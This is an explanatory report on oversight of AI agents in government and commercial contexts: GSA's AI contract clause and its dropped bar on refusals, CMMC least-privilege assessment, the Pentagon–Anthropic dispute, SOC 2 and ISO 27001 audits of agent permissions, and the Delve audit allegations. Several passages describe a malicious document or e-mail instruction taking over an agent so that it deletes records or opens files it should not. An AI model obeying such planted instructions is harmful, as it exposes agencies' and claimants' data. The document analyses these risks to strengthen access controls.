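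The government can respond by suspending use of the model. The final clause allows this "at any time", so the agency doesn't have to show that performance has declined. Suspension is the clause's strongest remedy for a misbehaving agent, but it is blunt. The benefits office can act faster by disabling the agent's account in its own database, without involving the vendor.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor may owe decommissioning costs, the reasonable expense of taking the system out of service. The March draft set no limit on these costs. The June draft let each contracting officer fill in a percentage cap, and the Coalition complained that companies couldn't judge the risk before bidding. GSA finally set the cap at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs.

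In both drafts, this liability arose only when the government ended a contract over the "unbiased AI principles" that M-26-04 also applies. Like that memo, the drafts set a special penalty for a model's political slant, and they left misuse of claimants' data to ordinary contract remedies.

### The bar on refusals

The March draft also said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It added that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the draft in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over how the military could use its model.

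Such a rule can conflict with a vendor's safeguards. A vendor may train a model to refuse certain requests, run a separate filter that blocks them, or program the surrounding software to require confirmation before a risky action. The sentence about retraining protected trained refusals. A filter or a confirmation step looks more like a discretionary policy that the vendor could switch off. Ramsden and Loring point out that a contractor reselling another company's model may be unable to override its refusals.

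For an agent, some of these safeguards act as limits on access. For example, a caseworker might ask an agent to delete 500 closed cases when the vendor's software requires a second person to approve any deletion of more than ten records. Because the March draft counted actions as data outputs, the agency could have argued that the vendor must remove this limit, even though it protects the agency from a caseworker's mistake or a malicious document that has taken over the agent. The prohibition would not have affected permissions that the agency set in its own database, so the danger was greatest for agencies that relied on the vendor's limits.

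The government's position has serious arguments behind it. Ramsden and Loring describe the aim as getting what the government pays for, without interference from the vendor's commercial or political calculations. A filter designed for the general public might block a legitimate analysis of malicious software, and a vendor could tighten its policy during a contract. GSA could meet much of this concern by requiring vendors to disclose their limits before the sale and specify which ones an agency may change. A general ban on refusals would also remove limits that the agency wants to keep.

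Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the bar on refusals. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed the same, and Ramsden and Loring discuss it as a current requirement. Jenner & Block reports that GSA removed it, along with the licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Jenner & Block is probably right. Ramsden and Loring place the bar in paragraph (b), but that paragraph of the June draft contains definitions, as the Coalition's paragraph-by-paragraph quotations show. The wording that Ramsden and Loring quote also matches the March draft. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention a bar on refusals, so GSA appears to have left it out of that version too.

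The final clause still overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it. But without the bar, a vendor's ordinary limits on use may not conflict with the clause. The government also seems to value them, since the seven-day notice requirement makes vendors report when the limits become weaker.

The Business Software Alliance raised a related objection that the June draft's "irrevocable" licence might prevent a vendor from cutting off a customer that was misusing the product. Vendors need to be able to do this in an emergency, but an agency that depends on an AI service also needs protection from a sudden shutdown over a commercial dispute.

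### How people received the final text

Several critics welcomed the changes. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a test for when records of the government's AI use reveal how it works, and GSA adopted a very similar one. Robles (2026) also notes in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the text includes changes industry groups had requested.

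The Alliance for Digital Innovation, however, said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had asked for a phased timetable. GSA allowed about three weeks between the memo and the effective date.

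In June, GSA asked commenters five questions, about the clause's scope, data ownership, the roles of different companies, how to pass terms on, and foreign control. None of the questions covered how much access an AI agent should have to government systems. GSA says formal rulemaking will include another comment period, but it has not set a date.

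## Security certification and AI in defence contracting

FedRAMP certifies a vendor's cloud service, and GSA's clause protects the data that goes into a language model. Neither examines an ordinary contractor's own computers, such as those of a machine shop that stores aircraft drawings on its network and lets an AI agent read them. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check such computers. In July 2026 it suspended the part of the program that would have sent outside assessors to many of these contractors.

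Defence contractors that handle sensitive government information have had to follow NIST's security standards since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. For years they mostly reported on their own compliance, and the reports were unreliable. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. CMMC certification was meant to verify that companies were doing what their contracts already required.

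### Three levels

The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The certification level a company needs depends on the information it handles. Federal contract information is routine material that the government doesn't intend to publish. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling.

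| Level | Information | Security requirements | Assessor under the full plan | Assessor during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | The company |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited private firm, every 3 years | The company, with some government assessments |
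| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every 3 years | Contracts can't require Level 3 |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The program office that needs the work chooses the level, and the company must hold that level when it wins the contract. In an outside Level 2 assessment, assessors read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures.

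### What the assessor checks about access

Level 2's 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, which is based on the federal control catalogue but is shorter and written for organizations outside the government. CMMC uses Revision 2, in which requirement 3.1.5 covers least privilege. Level 1 has no equivalent, though it does require a company to limit access to authorized users, their devices and the programs acting for them, and to limit users to the kinds of transactions they are permitted to carry out.

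Suppose a machine shop makes brackets for a military aircraft, and its estimator uses an AI agent to prepare price quotes. The agent needs one drawing and a price list, but it works through the estimator's account, which can open 4,000 drawings, all of them controlled information.

The agent clearly has more access than it needs, but it could still pass. NIST's assessment guide divides the 110 requirements into 320 objectives. The four for 3.1.5 concern privileged accounts and security functions, such as an administrator's power to create users, and opening a drawing involves neither. The requirement on permitted transactions also applies, but the shop defines those transactions, and "read drawings" would cover all 4,000 drawings. An assessor would have a much stronger objection if the agent ran under an administrator's account.

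Revision 3, which NIST issued in May 2024, fits AI agents better. Its least-privilege requirement is worded almost the same as AC-6, the federal control, so an assessor could ask why an agent quoting one bracket needs access to 3,999 other drawings. The Pentagon planned to adopt Revision 3 through an interim rule listed for July 2026, but had not published the rule by early September, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by a compliance software company. For agents, the new wording may matter more than the argument over who does the assessments.

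CMMC is stricter about failures than the ordinary federal process, in which an agency official can accept the risk of a system that fails AC-6, the least-privilege control. Under CMMC Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement. A contractor that scores at least 88 can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but it can postpone almost none worth more than one point. Least privilege is worth three, so the contractor must meet that requirement before receiving any Level 2 status.

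The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, had its own network assessed. It lists access control and least privilege among the measures that reduced its risk most, because they limit how far an intruder can move after breaking in. It thought much less of the paperwork, complaining of duplicate evidence and wording chosen mainly to satisfy assessors.

### Is the agent inside the assessment?

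CMMC certifies systems, not whole companies, as Elevate's *Cyber AB Town Hall 2026* explains. Any system that processes, stores or transmits controlled information is in scope for the assessment. The machine shop's agent reads controlled drawings, so the agent, the account it uses and the computer it runs on are all in scope. CMMC covers more than FedRAMP does, because FedRAMP's assessor doesn't examine the customer's own systems.

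If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the drawing leaves the shop whenever the agent sends it to the model. The vendor's service must then hold a FedRAMP certificate at the moderate level or meet an equivalent standard. In principle the two assessments fit together, since FedRAMP covers the vendor's computers and CMMC covers the shop's. But The Cyber AB calls the relationship between the programs "challenged and fraught with confusion", partly because a company has to work out for itself whether its supplier counts as a cloud provider.

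The shop could also keep the drawings on a separate network and run the agent elsewhere. The agent would then be out of scope, and CMMC would not limit its other permissions. But it couldn't open the drawings at all, which is a tighter restriction than 3.1.5 would impose. Assessments cost more when more systems are in scope, so CMMC gives companies a financial reason to keep AI away from controlled information. This is probably its strongest effect on agents' access at the moment, though it comes from the scoping rules rather than the least-privilege requirement.

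A contractor could instead leave the agent on the same network and tell employees not to use it with controlled drawings. CMMC's scoping rules have a category, normally with a lighter review, for equipment that could handle controlled information but isn't meant to. A written policy may be enough for an office computer whose user has read it, but it does little to restrain an AI agent, which might open the wrong folder because a customer's e-mail contained a malicious instruction.

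Timing is another weakness. If the shop installs its agent a month after an assessment, the next scheduled assessment is almost three years away. A significant change is supposed to trigger an earlier one, but the company has to recognize the change as significant. The Cyber AB says that controlling new software and cloud services has been one of its main difficulties since its own assessment.

### The cost, and the suspension

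The Pentagon planned four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and allowed contractors to assess themselves. Phase II would have started a year later and required many companies with controlled information to hire an outside assessor before competing for contracts. Level 3 reviews were due in November 2027 and full coverage in November 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended CMMC Phase II and all later milestones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that contracting officers must remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from current solicitations "as soon as practicable", and from existing contracts before the next option or at the next routine modification. Self-assessment continues, and the underlying security rules still apply.

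The department's main reason was cost. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the program "structurally incompatible" with a rapid expansion of the defence industry, as Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, report. The official figures vary widely because they count different things:

- GAO gives the Pentagon's earlier estimates for an assessment as $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type.
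- For a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2, the Pentagon estimated about $102,000, according to CSIS. Only about $31,000 of this goes to the assessment firm. The rest covers preparation, documents and staff time.
- The Small Business Administration's estimate is $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 with self-assessment, Secureframe reports. It affects more than 120,000 small businesses by the agency's count.

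By the Small Business Administration's numbers, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. CSIS points out that the Pentagon's lower estimate leaves out new systems and security staff because it assumes contractors already have the protections required since 2017. A company that never installed them faces a large bill, but that expense comes from the earlier requirement rather than from certification.

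The shortage of assessors is also disputed. GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025 and warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortfall. By August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 certified assessors. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) argues that the firms could have issued more than 2,900 Level 2 certificates by July, rather than the 1,717 they did issue, and blames unprepared contractors for the difference. Summit 7 sells CMMC services, so it has an interest in the program's return.

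The number of certificates grew from 1,074 at the end of March to about 2,000 by mid-August, the latest count from The Cyber AB. That total equals about 1% of the Pentagon's suppliers. Many of the others need only Level 1, so the 1% figure understates the program's progress, but most companies that need Level 2 have probably never had an outside assessor check anything, including an AI agent.

The Cyber AB argues against returning to self-assessment partly because its own internal reviews were less rigorous than later outside ones. It attributes this to the fact that the staff who look for faults are often the people whose work the faults reflect on. As the accreditation body, the Cyber AB would lose if the program ended, but the inspector general's finding of ten failures out of ten supports its argument.

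A task force spent the summer reviewing the program. Secureframe reports that the task force received about 1,100 responses from industry and others, totalling more than 11,000 pages. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the group had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, these include clearer marking of controlled information, a move to Revision 3, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II. When Hive Systems wrote on 30 October, the department had approved none of these steps and Phase II was still suspended.

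### Larger contractors and civilian agencies

Companies can still require certificates from each other despite the suspension. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers that handle controlled information to send proof of Level 2 certification by 30 July where the Pentagon's main contract required it. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers with Level 2 status, including self-assessed status, skip its cybersecurity risk survey. After the suspension, Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their buyers before cancelling an assessment. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by the security firm Redspin already had Level 2 or were still working toward it.

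CSIS found that large contractors had been requiring small suppliers to meet Level 2 even when they don't currently need controlled information, in case they receive some later. Sending those suppliers less information would often be cheaper, and it would apply least privilege to the supply chain.

On 23 June 2026, the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation again proposed a rule for civilian contracts that would apply Revision 3 to nearly every federal contractor that handles controlled information. The rule could fill the gap that GSA's clause leaves for contractors' internal AI tools, because a consultant whose own agent read claimants' files would have to justify the agent's access by its task. However, the rule relies on contractors' own statements, which no outside assessor would test. The council aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2026.

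### When a contractor misstates its security

Now that self-assessment is the normal method again, the main deterrent against dishonesty is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which helps because outsiders rarely know how a company's network is set up.

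A contractor posts its security score in a Pentagon database, and one of its senior officials affirms that it complies. If the official knows the claim is false and the company keeps sending invoices, the government can argue that it paid for security it didn't get. Nobody has to prove that an attacker stole anything, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. But an honest mistake isn't fraud, and the false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay.

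In 2025, MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million. The Justice Department said the company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was minus 142, but it didn't update the figure until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. The government also alleged that the company used an outside e-mail provider without confirming that the provider met FedRAMP's moderate standard. The public allegations concern missing security measures in general, not access control specifically.

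Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000, also in 2025, over allegations about a university laboratory doing cybersecurity research for the Pentagon. The government alleged that the laboratory had gone without antivirus software and a security plan for long periods, and that the university had submitted a score of 98 that didn't describe any real system handling the protected information. Access control wasn't a main allegation here either.

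In June 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 over two Navy contracts. Secureframe reports that government assessors gave it a score of minus 170, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. The published summary doesn't list the failures, but LOGZONE kept only 33 of the 313 points on the scale, and the access control requirements are worth 54 in total. It must therefore have failed some of those requirements, though not necessarily the one on least privilege.

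All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. None of the allegations involved an AI agent. The same reasoning would apply if the machine shop's owner knew that its agent ran under an administrator's account and affirmed compliance with 3.1.5 anyway. A claim based on 4,000 readable drawings would be much harder to win under Revision 2, because the shop could point to assessment objectives that don't mention ordinary files.

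The lawyers Ramish and Prince expect the suspension to increase contractors' legal risk, because an outside assessor might have caught a false score before the contractor sent an invoice. That risk may still be too small to change behaviour, since LOGZONE's settlement was less than the Small Business Administration's estimate of the cost of getting certified. Being caught also brings legal fees and a damaged reputation, but a small company that thinks detection is unlikely could still decide to take the chance.

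### Congress turns to AI security

Most of the requirements in earlier sections rest on general powers that officials chose to apply to AI, but defence purchasing is covered by more specific legislation. CMMC began with the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020, which required a consistent cybersecurity framework for the Pentagon's suppliers. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, deals with AI directly.

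Section 1513 of that act requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must address risks such as training data tampering, supply chain weaknesses, and model theft or exposure. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules to require companies that develop or host this AI to follow the standards. Congress suggested building on existing programs, including CMMC, and asked for a progress report by 16 June 2026.

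The section is mainly about protecting AI from people who might steal or corrupt it. A rule limiting which employees can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would fit easily. The Pentagon could also reasonably limit which drawings the model can read, though the fit is less obvious, because tampering does more harm when an agent has excessive access.

Four weeks after the deadline for the progress report, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of the program that Congress had suggested as a foundation. None of the reform options that Hive Systems describes is specifically about AI. Section 1513 gives the Pentagon a lasting duty to write AI security requirements, but contractors can't comply with a framework until it is in their contracts. The law also provides only limited stability because, although a later official can't repeal it by memo, officials still control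 much of the requirements' content and pace.

A Senate bill for fiscal 2027 would offer small businesses grants of up to $100,000 for CMMC Level 2 assessments. Its total budget of $50 million would cover 500 companies at the maximum amount.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to remove restrictions on AI. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models under an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

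The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government should decide how the military operates, and that commanders couldn't depend on a tool whose supplier might object during a mission. It also said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that AI could turn legally collected data into surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate.

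Anthropic refused the change in late February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. A buyer can normally switch suppliers when one rejects its terms, but the declaration also restricted other contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the military could use a model for, not which files or tools the model could reach. Without them, the Pentagon could still give each agent narrow permissions on the Pentagon's own systems. But GSA's first draft clause, which barred refusals, shows how a demand for unrestricted use can also put a vendor's technical safeguards at risk.

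Anthropic sued in March, winning one early ruling and losing another. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban and the declaration. Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate declaration made under title 41, the public contracts law, and scheduled arguments for May. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government could exclude the company.

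## SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Most defence contractors are again judging their own security now that the Pentagon has suspended outside assessments. Commercial software companies routinely pay for outside audits that no government runs. A company that sells AI assistants to large organizations will often have a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both, because its customers ask for them before signing. Both schemes cover access to computer systems but leave much of the detail to the company that pays for the audit.

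### What a SOC 2 report covers

A committee of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the SOC 2 criteria, which are in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Each criterion comes with advice on how to meet it, called "points of focus". According to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023), a 2022 update revised this advice but did not change the criteria.

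A company that wants a SOC 2 report pays an accounting firm to examine the company, and only licensed firms can issue the reports. Secureframe searched 24,041 records from AICPA's quality review program and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 examinations. The company chooses which of the five subjects in the criteria's title the report will cover, but the access criteria apply to all five.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company has designed suitable controls. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. For an AI agent, a Type 1 report might confirm that the company has a sensible procedure for approving permissions, but only a Type 2 report would show whether anyone had followed it. A buyer whose contract asks for "a SOC 2 report" could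 receive either type.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), better known as ISO 27001, sets out the other scheme's requirements. Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, publish it, and national standards bodies help write it. The certificate covers an organization's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks through which it handles security. A certification body, rather than ISO, issues the certificate. The organization pays that body to audit it, normally with a full audit every three years and shorter ones in between.

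The organization first assesses its risks and chooses controls, then checks its choices against the 93 controls in Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which must list the controls it considers necessary, explain why, record whether each one is in place, and justify leaving out any Annex A control. Few software companies could plausibly leave out access control, so a company with weak security is more likely to include it and interpret it loosely.

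A customer usually receives only the ISO 27001 certificate, which names the organization and the scope of the audit but doesn't describe any tests. The Statement of Applicability is more informative, and a buyer should ask for it. But ISO 27001's introduction describes the standard as a way to assess whether an organization can meet "the organization's own information security requirements", so two certified companies can give their AI agents very different amounts of access.

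### The access provisions

The table summarizes the main provisions on access and adds a question that an auditor could ask about an AI agent under each.

| Provision | What it requires | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC6.1 | Protect information assets with access security measures | Does the agent have its own login? |
| SOC 2, CC6.2 | Register and authorize users before issuing credentials, and remove credentials when authorization ends | Who approved the agent's account, and when? |
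| SOC 2, CC6.3 | Grant, change and remove access by role, responsibility or system design, considering least privilege and separation of duties | Why does the agent need each permission? |
| ISO 27001, 5.15 | Set access rules based on business and security requirements | Do the rules cover agents? |
| ISO 27001, 5.18 | Grant, review, change and remove access rights under the organization's own policy | When did someone last review the agent? |
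| ISO 27001, 8.2 | Restrict and manage privileged access | Can the agent create accounts or change security settings? |
| ISO 27001, 8.3 | Restrict access to information under the organization's own policy | Which files can the agent open? |

Only CC6.3 mentions least privilege, and it requires a company to give the concept "consideration". AC-6, the federal control, is stricter because it allows only the access that assigned tasks require. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* maps AC-6 to all four ISO controls in the table and to a fifth on utility programs that can override other controls. But the mapping shows only that these controls deal with the same subject as AC-6. A company could satisfy ISO control 8.3 by following its own generous access policy.

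CC6.3 gives a customer one way to tighten the standard. The company must manage access to meet its "objectives", which in a SOC 2 examination include its commitments to customers. AICPA notes that these commitments often appear in contracts and can reflect one customer's needs. The benefits office could have its vendor promise that AI agents will open a claimant's conversation only after a caseworker reports a fault. If the vendor included that promise in the examination, the auditor could measure the controls against that specific commitment.

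The SOC 2 advice is inconsistent about software. Under CC6.1, it recommends identifying software before it accesses information, and registering new software before giving it credentials. Under CC6.2 and CC6.3, it recommends periodic reviews to find "individuals" who have access unnecessarily, which a company could take to mean employees only. Auditors don't have to assess every point of advice. ISO's companion guidance is clearer, at least for privileged access. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.2*, the guidance is meant to limit this access to authorized people, software components and services.

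### Auditing an agent's permissions

Suppose the company that sells the benefits office its assistant also uses 50 AI agents in its own business. One handles fault reports. It reads the conversation in which the fault occurred, checks the error logs, and drafts a reply for an engineer. Together, the agents have 1,000 permissions.

The auditor would begin with an inventory, comparing the company's own list of agents with the non-user accounts in its login system. An account that matches nothing on the list might belong to a forgotten agent. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also needs the accounts that the company deleted during the period it covers. An agent that ran from April to May won't appear on a list made in June, even if it read every customer's conversations while it ran.

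Each agent needs an **owner**, a named person who can say what it is for. ISO's control 5.9 requires an inventory of information and related assets that includes their owners. If the fault-report agent's owner has left the company, probably nobody will notice when the agent stops needing access to an old archive.

The auditor then checks that someone approved the agent's access. Under CC6.2, access must be authorized before credentials are issued, so the dates of both matter. The AICPA advises that the owner of the information should authorize access to it. For the fault-report agent, that owner is the person responsible for customers' conversations, who has more reason to refuse than the developer who built the agent.

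Evidence of **periodic review** should include the permission list from before and after the review. If a manager approved all 1,000 permissions in four minutes, the signature is very weak evidence of review. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company has described, so their wording also matters. A company that promises only that "managers review access every quarter" might pass with a set of signed forms. If it promises to remove permissions that an agent hasn't used for 90 days, the auditor can look for any that are still active.

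Finally, the auditor takes a **sample** of permissions and compares each one with the agent's task.

### How much can a sample find?

Suppose 5% of the 1,000 permissions, or 50, are excessive, and the auditor picks 25 at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being justified, so the auditor has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding nothing wrong.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one excessive permission, the auditor needs a sample large enough to bring the chance of finding none down to 5%. Solving 0.95^n = 0.05 gives n = 58.4, so the auditor must check 59. The same calculation works for other rates:

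| Excessive permissions | Chance that a sample of 25 finds none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |

These figures treat the picks as independent, which slightly overstates the chance of missing a problem when the auditor draws from a limited pool.

If the auditor finds one of the 50 bad permissions, the company may correct it as an isolated slip and leave the other 49 in place, unless the auditor insists on a wider search. Random sampling is also poor at finding a single dangerous permission. If one of the 1,000 permissions lets an agent export every customer's conversations, a sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it.

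Sampling accounts instead of permissions can also miss the agents entirely. If the company has 2,500 accounts and 50 belong to agents, a random sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of including no agents. The auditor should therefore sample agents separately. Better still, a short program could compare all 1,000 live permissions with the approved list, and the auditor could use the time saved to check whether the approvals made sense.

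Excess access is often much more common than 5%, as with the automated GitHub jobs in Parkinson and colleagues' example. When nearly every job has too many permissions, almost any sample will include one that does, so bad luck is an unlikely reason for an auditor to find none. More likely, the auditor had no precise description of each job to compare its permissions with.

### Agents outside the assessment

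An auditor can't find excessive permissions in an agent that the assessment doesn't cover. The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 can apply to a whole organization, a division, a function or a particular type of information. Under ISO 27001, the organization sets the boundaries of its own management system, although it must consider how its work depends on that of other organizations.

The benefits office's vendor might reasonably define the audit's scope as "the assistant service", meaning the servers, databases and engineers that keep the product running. The fault-report agent could fall outside that scope because it belongs to the customer support department and works inside a help-desk program rented from another company. The audit report could then be accurate even if the agent had access to every conversation the company holds, including the claimants'.

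A good auditor would object if the company had promised to protect those conversations and left out a system that reads them, but the auditor has to know that the agent exists. A customer can help by asking the vendor to list every AI agent that handles the customer's data and identify which ones the audit covered. The benefits office's own case database is outside the vendor's audit, just as it is outside a FedRAMP assessment.

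### Criteria written for AI

ISO and IEC published a separate standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, in December 2023. Like ISO 27001, it combines a management system with a list of controls. Some of these controls would help an auditor examine an agent. For example, the organization must keep use of the AI within its intended purpose. It must also decide when to record event logs, and at a minimum record them while the system is in use. A written purpose would give the auditor the task description that is often missing. But ISO 42001 has no equivalent of AC-6, so an organization could document an agent thoroughly and still give it far more permissions than it needs.

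AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments on proposed changes until mid-January, according to its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The current criteria date from before companies used AI agents widely. A rule that agents need their own accounts and reviews would remove the ambiguity about "individuals".

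At least one newer private scheme, AIUC-1, is specifically about AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025, and the scheme's requirements include limits on the data and systems an agent can reach. A buyer could ask for AIUC-1 alongside a SOC 2 report, though AIUC-1 has a much shorter track record.

### Do the audits improve security?

Preparing for an audit probably does some good, because a company has to list its systems, name people responsible for them and keep records of its decisions. Some companies would otherwise do none of this. ISO 27001 also requires internal audits, and when an organization finds a failure, it must consider whether similar ones exist elsewhere. If a company found that one of the 50 agents had an excessive permission, this rule should lead it to check the other 49.

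It is harder to show that certification reduces breaches. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones isn't enough, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Better monitoring can also make a certified company look worse by revealing breaches that another company would miss.

Stronger evidence about what can happen when a company chooses and pays its own auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings.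 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment is a reason to take the conflict seriously, even though security auditors have professional standards and reputations to protect, and accountants in the United States work in a very different setting. Judging whether an agent needs a permission also leaves more room for leniency than measuring pollution does, because the judgment is partly a matter of opinion, while a pollution reading can be checked against a second one.

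Competition on price and speed adds to the pressure. Sean Linton, who chairs AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy there were signs that "'fast and easy' may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". Some accountants told the magazine that software had made their examinations more efficient, but that the software's marketing pushed firms to cut corners.

### The allegations about Delve

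In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a compliance software company, of producing fake audits. Delve helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other frameworks, and had raised $32 million in July 2025. The author, deepdelver (2026), claimed in *Delve* to work for one of the company's customers and to have investigated with people at several others.

In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and lists its controls, while the auditor must design the tests and write the conclusions. The central allegation, made by deepdelver, is that Delve generated the tests and conclusions itself from a template, often before the customer had described its system, and that audit firms then signed them.

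The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet linked to draft reports. deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about device security in 493. All 259 Type 2 reports recorded that no customer had left and that no security incident had occurred during the period, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

It is hard to believe that none of the 259 companies lost a customer during the period. If each company had a 95% chance of losing none, which is generous, and the companies were independent, the chance of this happening would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000.

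Delve denies the allegations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data to run a smear campaign. He described the posts as a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and pointed out that every compliance platform uses policy templates. He also conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacted with audit work.

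The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its program. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways".

Templates could explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words. They are a weaker explanation for identical test results, which are supposed to record what an auditor found at each company. Most of the leaked files were drafts, and Delve reportedly told one customer that a draft was only a starting point. deepdelver answered that the final reports it compared had the same text as the drafts. Kaushik's reply doesn't directly address the 259 matching conclusions. Even so, the accuser is anonymous and the data came from a leak, which doesn't settle whether the files are genuine.

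If the allegations are true, the reports are almost useless for judging an AI agent's access. A company with 50 agents would have received the same tests as a company with none. According to deepdelver, one customer replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own security. The customer's report still had the same controls and conclusions as the others, so nobody had tested many of the measures the customer had described.

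The price was another warning sign. By deepdelver's account, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

### Who checks the auditors?

According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its program must have another accounting firm review their auditing work every three years. A busy firm can issue hundreds of SOC 2 reports in that time, so the findings depend heavily on which ones the reviewer reads.

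The AICPA has become concerned about the problem the Delve allegations describe. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's Peer Review Board has been watching firms that issue many SOC 2 reports, including those that use outside software platforms. One risk it identified is that different customers' reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that new guidance encourages reviewers to examine several SOC 2 engagements at such firms and check how the firms use templates. Comparing reports should expose copied conclusions much more easily than reading one carefully.

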